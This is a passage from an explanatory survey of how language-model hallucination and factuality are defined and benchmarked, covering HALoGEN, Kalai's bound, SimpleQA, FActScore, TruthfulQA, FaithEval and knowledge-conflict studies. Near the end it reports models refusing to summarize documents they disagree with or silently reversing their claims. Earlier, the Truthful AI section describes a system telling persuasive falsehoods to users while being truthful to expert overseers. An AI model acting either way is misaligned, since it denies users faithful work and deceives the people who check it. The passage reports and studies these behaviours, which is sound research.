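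Calderon and colleagues infer what a model has stored from its behaviour. The hundred words of lead-in might sometimes help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored, although the researchers removed facts that seemed guessable. Encoding rates may also be lower outside Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts. Still, the results change how we should read PreciseWikiQA. When a strong model gets a question wrong, its answer often contradicts something it has stored, and more training text may not help. A "false" refusal may correctly indicate that the model can't retrieve an answer that was in its training data.

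### Sorting errors by what the training data contain

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) started from model errors and searched large text collections for possible sources. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine areas, and they collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models. They sorted a selection of the false claims into three types. The last column of the table applies the definition from *HalluLens*.

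| Type | What the training data contain | Example | Hallucination under *HalluLens*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | The model names the wrong college for a US senator, although the data include the right one | Yes, unless the data also support the wrong college |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact that misleads out of context | The model's code imports a Python package that doesn't exist, but the name occurs in someone's program | No, if the passage counts as support |
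| C | Neither | The model describes a meeting between two people about whom the data contain too little to rule it out | Yes |

The training data commonly contained the correct information about the senators' education, but for software packages it often contained the invented name itself. The researchers found 28 of OLMo's 73 invented package names in its training data, and 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 in C4, a public collection of web text. Some were parts of other packages, some were private files within a project, and some had once existed but were now obsolete. The source text could therefore be accurate even when the model used the name wrongly.

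Another task asked about impossible meetings, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The names in each pair rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the story from anywhere. Ravichander and colleagues classified these errors as Type A if the data contained both people's dates of birth and death. Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844, so a reader can infer that they never met, even if no document states this. Anyone checking an answer against training data therefore has to decide which inferences count, as they would when checking a summary.

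Better recall might prevent Type A errors, and cleaner data might prevent some Type B errors. For Type C errors, the model needs either a new source or the ability to abstain.

### Why error-free data still lead to false statements

Kalai and colleagues showed that flawless training data still lead to errors. Their result holds for a model that has only been pretrained, if it matches its training data well in a certain statistical sense.

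Their proof compares writing an answer with judging one. Let V be the set of valid responses, including "I don't know", and let E be the set of plausible but false ones. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every response, so we can turn it into a judge by accepting any response with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false responses. We then test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid text from the training distribution and half random errors. In the simplest version, without prompts, the result is:

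err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false response, and err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge misclassifies. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when wrong responses far outnumber right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses the judge accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

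Correct spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it and rarely makes spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training data, nothing else in the data distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose ten training examples each give a birthday. Ann's appears four times, Ben's three times, and Cara's, Dev's and Eli's once each. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of examples, so it is 3/10. This is also an estimate, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next example will be about someone new. A calibrated model gives dates for new people about as often as the training text would, and almost all of these dates are wrong. The model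 may remember Cara's birthday perfectly, but her single appearance matters because it indicates how many other people the sample has missed.

For N training examples, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The number m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With ten examples, the third term is about 15, so the bound is negative and rules out no error rate. With 100 million examples, an sr of 0.20 and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or an error rate of at least 18.0 per cent. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, it falls to 7.7 per cent. The familiar claim that if a fifth of facts appear only once, a fifth of answers will be wrong is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. The approximation is close, since Kalai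 and colleagues also show that with 100 million examples some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most 20.1 per cent.

The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) restates that earlier result as the claim that a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the total probability of what the training data left out. It adds that one version of the earlier bound becomes uninformative when the training set is large enough, unless we assume something about how probable the unseen facts are.

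This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that said "I don't know" about every birthday missing from its training text would make no errors of this kind. It would be badly calibrated by the theorem's definition, because abstentions would be more common in its answers than in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept this and say that later training should make models depart from calibration. They also observe that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times in the training text. The theorem explains made-up answers about facts the model never saw, but not why GPT-5 fails to recall a fact it has stored.

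### Secret, contradictory and fictional data

The training-data standard is hard to apply when a model's training data isn't public. Ravichander and colleagues traced package names invented by eight models, of which only OLMo has public training data. As substitutes, they searched two public collections, C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a name appears in C4, it was probably in Llama's training data, but its absence from C4 doesn't rule that out, because part of Llama's data is undisclosed.

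Even with full access to the training data, an evaluator would find contradictions in it. The data can include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya. According to Bang and colleagues, a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so the answer "Kenya" is not one. This makes the standard more lenient as the data grow. A developer could lower a model's measured hallucination rate by adding conspiracy websites to its training data, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

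We might instead require a claim to agree with most of the relevant passages, but that would favour popular myths over little-known corrections. We could give reliable sources more weight, but then someone has to decide which sources are reliable, which brings back the outside oracle the definition was meant to avoid.

Fiction causes a similar problem. If the training data include a short story in which the 2024 Olympics take place on Mars, the rule, read literally, accepts "Mars" as an answer to a factual question. The story should count as support only for claims about what happens in it. *HALoGEN* allows for this by including facts taken out of context in Type B. But an evaluator then has to work out what each document asserts and in what setting, not just look for a matching sentence.

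### What a match with the training text proves

For a few models with open training data, anyone can now search for such sentences. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models with everything the model was trained on. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

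The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps those that are long or unusual, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. An average answer takes about four and a half seconds. The search is fast because it uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a training document with the same words and often follow a link to the original web page.

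Under the training-data standard, a match is at most a reason to read the document. It proves that the words were in the training data, but the document may not support the claim, since the words may come from a story, a joke or a passage that goes on to deny them. In one of the tool's examples, a phrase from a model's Tolkien-style tale matches fan fiction about hobbits. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as evidence or citations.

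Failing to find a match proves even less, because the data may express the same fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in computer code, where renaming variables breaks up the matching text. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source first or near the top, although it did better on very short ones.

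A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the fact from many other pages, or put the same words together by itself. To establish a cause, researchers would have to know what the model would have written if it hadn't been trained on that document. Influence functions estimate such effects mathematically and work on a small scale, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

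## Judging an answer against the real world

In everyday use, a statement is true if the world is the way the statement describes it. Philosophers call this the correspondence idea of truth. "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris" is true because the Games took place there, and it would still be true if every document and every training set named another city. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) uses a more modest version that fits a range of philosophical theories, in which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

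No grader can measure factuality by comparing a sentence with the world directly. To check the host city, we read a record of the Games, and even someone who watched the opening ceremony in person compares the sentence with a memory. Every test of factuality therefore needs a substitute for the world, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia, a web search or a panel of people, and errors or gaps in that substitute can make the results wrong. People aren't necessarily a reliable substitute. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI judges with access to checking tools agreed with the reference verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It also cites earlier work in which an assertive tone skewed people's sense of how many errors an answer contained.

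### Fixed answer keys

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, uses an answer key. Each question must have one answer that will not change, so a question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season. One annotator wrote each question and its answer and linked to a supporting web page. A second annotator answered independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites.

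Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. After setting aside that person's own mistakes and those of the automatic grader, they found real faults in 2.8 per cent and estimated an error rate of about 3 per cent for the whole test. Some faults come from sources that disagree, such as History.com and Wikipedia, which give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Other questions have more than one right answer. For example, a question about the year a Canadian exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce has two, because the car was shown in both 2014 and 2015. The check would miss a mistake that several websites repeat, because all three people would probably find the same wrong answer.

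Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and dropped 809 questions whose source websites restrict how AI developers use their pages. They then compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12 per cent), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The original estimate was only 3 per cent. The difference may be partly because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that several leading models all got wrong, which would include questions with a faulty answer key, since these mark models wrong even when they answer correctly.

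They also had to decide how close a number must be to count as true. The original key gives 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, so the answer 8,333 failed. Under the new key, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct, so 8,333 passes. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

That score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct. If a test has N questions and a model attempts A of them and gets C right, then:

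F1 = 2C / (N + A)

Another guess therefore raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. At an F1 of 50 per cent, for example, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that F1 can reward guessing and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right one gained one, a model would need to get more than 90 per cent of its attempts right to finish above zero, which none of the models they tested in 2024 did.

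The table shows September 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, in per cent, for models working without web search. Developers have since released newer models.

| Model | Attempted | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

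When Claude Opus 4 gave an answer, it was about as reliable as the top-scoring models, but its F1 was about half theirs because it declined most questions. None of these figures shows how often models err in everyday use, because the original test includes only questions that at least one OpenAI model had failed. With web search, models score almost perfectly, so Haas and colleagues recommend the test only for measuring memory. The grader checks only the direct answer, so invented details that the answer key doesn't cover don't affect the score.

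Newer tests make similar compromises. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that reflect the interests of many users, but its memory test requires Wikipedia to support every answer and includes only facts that are static or tied to a date. The wider suite also shows how loosely developers use the word "factuality". Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four dimensions of it, including whether an answer is grounded in the documents provided, which is context-faithfulness.

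### Checking every claim in a long answer

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and nobody can write a key for all of them in advance. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split the text into atomic facts and look each one up. They do not ask whether a fact is true in some global sense. In their view truth should be relative to a source that users consider trustworthy, and they ask only whether that source supports the fact. Let y be a model's response, A(y) the list of atomic facts in it, and C the source. The factual precision of the response is:

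f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(y))

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it doesn't decline. If Wikipedia supports six of the ten facts in a biography, contradicts one and doesn't mention three, the biography's precision, f(y), is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Leaving out the three unmentioned facts would raise it to 6/7, or 86 per cent.

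In 2023 Min and colleagues had people check model-written biographies of 183 individuals against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 per cent of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3 per cent in ChatGPT's, and 71.5 per cent in those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. They then examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were marked unsupported because the relevant pages didn't mention them. One of these, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, may well be true. Liu and colleagues' formal scheme would class most such claims as "unknown", but FActScore, the measure Min and colleagues used, counts them with the errors.

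In one case Wikipedia itself was wrong. An article's text said the film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, "various" debut awards, while a table in Wikipedia listed only one. PerplexityAI repeated the text, and the annotator marked the claim as unsupported. FActScore assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, that whether it supports a claim isn't debatable, and that every fact is equally important. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there.

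Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check material against reliable published sources, so editors may not add something just because they know it is true. A high FActScore therefore means that a model agrees with an encyclopedia whose editors try to agree with published sources. If those sources share a mistake, a model scores higher for repeating it than for correcting it.

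Min and colleagues also automated the check, and their experiments show why the judge needs a source. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts from memory, it gave a score of 82.1 per cent, almost twice the human figure of 42.5 per cent. When given Wikipedia passages, it lowered the score to 47.6 per cent.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. It breaks an answer into facts, fills in vague references, discards facts irrelevant to the question, and searches for evidence on the rest. *FactBench* (2024) gives SAFE's two labels as supported and refuted, while *FactAlign* (2024), which follows SAFE's procedure, calls them "Supported" and "Not Supported". The second wording is more accurate when the search finds no evidence about a claim, since that doesn't refute the claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a similar but faster checker, labels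 both contradicted and unverifiable claims "unsupported".

Searching the whole web instead of just Wikipedia may change the verdicts less than expected. FactAlign replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure, and the numbers of supported and unsupported claims still correlated with those from Google at 0.93 and 0.82. This is evidence that the two sources largely agree, but it doesn't show that either is right.

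How claims are extracted and filtered can matter as much as the source used to check them. *VERISCORE* (2024) examined five texts in which SAFE had discarded 11 per cent of the claims as irrelevant, and found that 58 per cent of the discarded claims were relevant. VERISCORE tries to extract only verifiable claims, because many sentences express opinions or advice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) endorses that change and criticises FActScore's extraction method as specific to biographies.

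Precision alone also rewards brevity, since a model can score 100 per cent by stating one supported fact. SAFE therefore adds a form of recall, which compares the number of supported facts with a target number K. With K = 32, an answer with eight supported facts and no errors has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 25 per cent. Evaluators have to choose K themselves, because no fact about the world determines how much a good answer should say.

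### Mistakes that people often write

Training data and reality conflict most clearly where people repeat a falsehood so often that a model learns it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. This answer is factually wrong, but it is good by the training-data standard because people usually continue the sentence that way.

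TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. It counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though astrologers would accept it. A model that answers "No comment" every time counts as perfectly truthful because it asserts nothing false, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately.

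In 2021 the best model gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, and only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. A person with internet access scored 94 and 87 per cent. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. A model that is better at imitating human text is also more likely to repeat superstitions, at least before developers train it to do anything else. Lin and colleagues considered whether the unusual style of the questions was to blame, but larger models did better on questions with the same form that didn't involve misconceptions. The researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the 58 per cent doesn't measure how often the model was right in general.

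These results are now of historical interest. According to Bang and colleagues, TruthfulQA is now in training data and models have saturated it, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. They also found faults in its scoring and its answer key. The most common scoring method doesn't have the model write an answer. It uses whichever of several fixed answers the model assigns the highest probability, and that probability can depend on tone as well as content. When they tested Llama-3.1-405B, they judged that more than 200 of the answers this method marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct.

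Some entries in the key are wrong or too simple. According to one, no strong scientific evidence shows that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, which some studies dispute. According to another, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but the question didn't specify recreational use, and Thailand decriminalized the drug for a time after the test came out. The key also lists the source of "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" as unknown. Llama-3.1 answered that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence, which was more informative than the key but was marked wrong.

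Lin and colleagues had checked their answer key before publication. They showed an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher disagreed with 7 per cent of their verdicts. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. This format could not reveal most of the problems found later, because someone choosing between two given answers has no reason to propose a third.

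### Who decides contested claims?

The kindergarten entry is hard to correct because its truth depends on how one weighs a body of research. Bang and colleagues avoid such disputes by defining hallucination without reference to the world. Evans and colleagues think society should address them. They propose that AI systems should avoid stating falsehoods and that institutions should check whether the systems do.

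Their main concern is that one system could hold millions of private conversations, telling each listener the falsehood most likely to persuade them while telling the truth to experts who might expose it. A rule against harmful falsehoods would require investigators to trace the harm. An honesty rule, under which systems must say only what they believe, would require a way to identify a machine's beliefs, and training could still reward a system for believing whatever it was useful to say. A truthfulness rule, which judges whether the statement is true, avoids these problems.

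Judging answers against the context or the training data would not protect the public in the same way. Suppose a company gives its sales chatbot a brochure saying that the company's hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only part of the spectrum. A chatbot that repeats the brochure is faithful to its context. Evans and colleagues would still treat the statement as a falsehood, one the company could be responsible for because it supplied the misleading information.

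Nobody has complete access to the truth, so the standard proposed in "Truthful AI" doesn't demand perfection. It forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. One test of negligence is to put comparable systems in the same situation. If almost all of them would describe the hats more accurately or admit that they don't know, the chatbot was negligent. The same test could excuse a system that gave the outdated answer "Tokyo" with no way to know the date, but not one that knew the date and could have searched.

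For contested questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would judge a statement by how confidently it is made. A system would break the rule if it flatly asserted that there is no effect, but not if it gave the same opinion and added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. To settle the remaining cases, they discuss institutions modelled on courts, Wikipedia or prediction markets, whose verdicts could be revised.

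They anticipate several objections. One is that developers might attach a caveat to every sentence. They reply that users would find this irritating and choose other systems. Another is that a system could mislead people with carefully selected truths. They suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after a day of independent research. A system bound to avoid negligent falsehoods could not easily answer no if the true answer were yes.

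They take the risk of political capture more seriously. A government or company that controlled the evaluators could use them for censorship or propaganda, and even honest evaluators might entrench today's mistakes. They propose punishing only egregious falsehoods, allowing tentative dissent and giving little weight to precedent. This would limit the damage from honest mistakes but help less against capture, because a captured institution would also decide which falsehoods are egregious.

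The limits of evaluators' knowledge have also become a bigger problem since 2021, when Evans and colleagues could still write that groups of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions. If a system understands a subject better than its evaluators, they must either penalise claims they can't verify, and so lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept them and risk deception. Evans and colleagues suggest that trusted AI systems could help to evaluate others, but they present this as a problem that still needs research.

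### Worlds with a complete record

When a program builds a world and keeps a full record of it, nobody has to judge what is true in that world. *HalluWorld*, from May 2026, uses three such settings. In the gridworlds, a model reads descriptions of small rooms with objects, doors, fire and rising water, then answers questions about them. The program records where everything is, so it can generate the answers to all 839 questions. The chess part has 350 questions on positions from real puzzles. By default, the program first plays 14 random legal moves so that the model can't rely on a memorized game, and a chess engine computes the answers. For the 529 terminal questions, the model reads a log, usually 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, of the commands that a software agent ran on a Linux computer.

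The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for five of the models.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 44.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 |

The comparison favours the reasoning models, which could use about 16,000 tokens to think, while the others had 256 tokens for the whole reply. Error rates also varied widely between types of question, which can't be seen from the averages. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4 per cent of questions about what it could currently see and 25.3 per cent of those about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood would leave passable. In the terminal setting, it was wrong on 0.9 per cent of questions about cause and effect and 23.1 per cent of those that tested whether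 the log contained enough evidence for an answer.

More reasoning did not always help. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on cause and effect in the gridworlds from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent. On one level, when the same model answered without reasoning, an accurate notice explaining the rules raised its error rate from 28.4 to 42.0 per cent.

The context in these worlds contains all the evidence a model needs, so judging an answer by context-faithfulness or by factuality usually gives the same result. The results differ when the designers add false information. In one version of the chess test, the model sees the correct board together with a line of standard notation in which two pieces have swapped places. The designers treat the board as the truth, and GPT-5.5's error rate rises from 0.3 to 4.0 per cent. Even with a complete record of where the pieces are, someone still has to decide which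 of two conflicting descriptions the model should trust. Such a test also cannot show whether a model knows anything about the outside world, such as where the 2024 Olympics took place.

The terminal answers are also less certain than the chess answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of how the computer's files had changed, and rated whether the log was sufficient to answer each one. The designers kept only the questions with the highest rating. Fixed rules score the replies, but if GPT-5.4 misread a log, the answer key contains that mistake.

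## What models do when a supplied document contradicts what they learned

Researchers study this conflict by asking a model the same question twice. The model first answers without a document, which shows what it has learned. The second time, the researchers add a passage that supports a different answer and record whether the model keeps its first answer, adopts the passage's or gives another.

Many of them report a memorization ratio:

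M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage. If a model keeps its answer to 20 of 100 questions, adopts the passage's answer to 60 and answers the rest some other way, the ratio is 25 per cent. A model that keeps 2 answers, adopts 6 and gives 92 other replies has the same ratio, because the formula leaves out those other replies. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also points out that a low ratio doesn't show whether a model gave up a learned answer or never knew it.

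### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

Early experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether models answer from the document or from their training data. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping names in passages. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

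Their main model was T5, further trained to answer questions from a passage. They kept the questions it answered correctly from the original text, but didn't test whether it could answer them without a passage. If it gave the same answer after the swap, they took this as a sign of memory. The memorization ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from the model's own training set and 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set. It was only 1.5 per cent when the answers had not appeared there, so most of the model's tendency to repeat the original answer came from the question-and-answer training. On familiar material, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15 per cent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent at 11 billion.

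Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault and reduced it from 29.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent by adding passages with swapped names to the training data. Supplying more passages had a similar effect. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model trained to read many passages at once had ratios below 3.6 per cent on one set of questions and 8.5 per cent on another.

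Replacing a name in a passage to make it false often leaves clues to the original name. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, where a sentence calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." despite the altered sentence. The researchers suspected that models were rejecting such passages because they were clumsy, and would accept better ones.

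To test this, they had each model answer a question and explain its answer, and used the explanation as a written record of its memory. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. For the capital of the Kingdom of France, it wrote that Néma has the royal palace and that the French government's website lists Néma as the capital. An entailment classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own explanation and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, so the remaining answers were fairly firm. Finally, the model chose among its learned answer, the new one and "uncertain".

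The table shows how often, in per cent, three of the eight models kept their learned answer (the memorization ratio). The questions come from PopQA, which covers people, places and creative works.

| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the learned answer | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| One for, two against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| One for, one against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
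| Two for, two against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| Two for, one against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

When both passages contradicted the learned answer, the eight models' ratios ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 per cent. Xie and colleagues repeated the name-swapping test on their own models and again found that these models tended to keep their learned answers, especially the commercial ones. With the same models and kind of question, the way the researchers wrote the passage changed the result. This explains the disagreement between the two papers better than comparing them directly could, since the papers used very different models.

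Xie and colleagues describe the models' behaviour with mixed evidence as confirmation bias. The case for this is weaker with one passage on each side. An even-handed model would choose its learned answer about half the time, and two of the eight models chose it less often than that. With two passages on each side, all eight favoured their learned answer. ChatGPT also needed fuller evidence to change its answer than to keep it. It chose the contradicting answer 56.7 per cent of the time when both sides had a full passage, but only 18.8 per cent when the contradicting passage was cut to its bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

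### FaithEval

Language models had improved a great deal by the time Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 of them on about 4,900 questions. The benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tells each model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". It has three parts:

- Unanswerable contexts (2,400 questions) lack the information needed. One gives figures for commuters in Dallas in 2015, but the question is about 2009. The correct reply is "unknown".
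- Inconsistent contexts (1,500 questions) contain documents that support different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The correct reply is "conflict".
- Counterfactual contexts (1,000 questions) support a false answer to a multiple-choice question from school science. The correct reply is the false answer.

GPT-4o wrote the altered passages, and another model checked that each supported the intended answer and no other. Human annotators also reviewed the unanswerable and inconsistent contexts. For the counterfactual contexts, Ming and colleagues relied on matching words in the answer and the passage, after a pilot in which people almost always agreed with that method. The exact answer phrase appears in only 68.9 per cent of the counterfactual passages, but the results were similar when they used only the passages containing it.

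The table gives the percentage of correct replies for six models. The counterfactual scores come from *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), which gives numbers for the results that Ming and colleagues show in a chart.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 | 47.5 |
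| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 85.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.9 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6 | 37.2 | 68.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.3 | 2.6 | 75.7 |

Without any passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3 per cent of the science questions correctly, the highest score of any model. On the counterfactual passages it ranked 17th of 18 models. Mistral-7B had the lowest score without a passage but ranked third on the counterfactual ones. A high score without a passage did not always go with a low rank on the counterfactual ones, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third without the passages and second with them.

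Phi-3-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, had the highest counterfactual score of the 18 models, so it looks the most faithful if you read only the last column. But it almost never replied "unknown" or "conflict", so it may just take an answer from whatever text it receives.

The instruction to report conflicts also lowered accuracy on questions with ordinary, consistent passages. In Ming and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90 to 85 per cent and GPT-4o from 85 to 83. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 5,781 examples and found that they still handled contradictions poorly and tended to favour whichever evidence came first.

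### When "wood is magnetic" is the correct answer

One counterfactual question in FaithEval asks which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water. The supplied passage attributes the floating to magnetism, citing centuries of observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. FaithEval therefore marks "wood is magnetic" as correct, and a model that explains floating by buoyancy gets no credit.

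Grading answers against the passage is reasonable, because the instruction limits the model to the passage. People scored 95 per cent on a sample of these questions, so the passages are clear enough. But the question is about real branches and real water, and nothing in the prompt presents the passage as fiction or asks the model to suppose that it is true. A model that gives the true answer has disobeyed the instruction, but we can't tell from its score whether it overlooked the passage or read it and thought it was wrong.

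The counterfactual score is useful to a company that wants a chatbot to answer from its staff handbook, even where the handbook differs from common practice. The score is probably not a good reason for a school to choose Phi-3-mini over GPT-4o as a science tutor.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) also supplies false passages, but unlike FaithEval it counts the true answer as correct whatever the prompt tells the model to do. One comparison used questions about events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs. When the prompt allowed o4-mini to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle conflicts with the answer it believed, it adopted the false answer 33.9 per cent of the time. When another prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or abstain, that figure rose to 87.0 per cent. FaithEval's scoring method would count this rise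 as a large improvement.

The checking prompt also reduced o4-mini's accuracy with true passages, from 85.8 to 64.2 per cent, mostly because the model abstained. All five models that Lai and Huang tested on these older events adopted more false answers with this prompt, and the increase was larger on questions they could answer unaided. The prompt combines two instructions, to check the passage and to give it priority. On a set of later events, the researchers used the priority instruction without the checking instruction, and this alone made the models adopt more false answers.

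A request for a summary is less ambiguous than the wood question, because it is clearly about the document. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which the model would accept in one document and reject in the other. They tested 22 model versions from eight families. All of them summarized the documents they disagreed with less faithfully than the ones they agreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to 66.7 per cent of the documents it disagreed with.

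These figures combine very different failures. Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer, but count a refusal, or a correction within the summary, as unfaithful. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet often refused, which a reader would notice. One version of Tulu-3 70B reversed the document's claim without warning in 46.9 per cent of cases.

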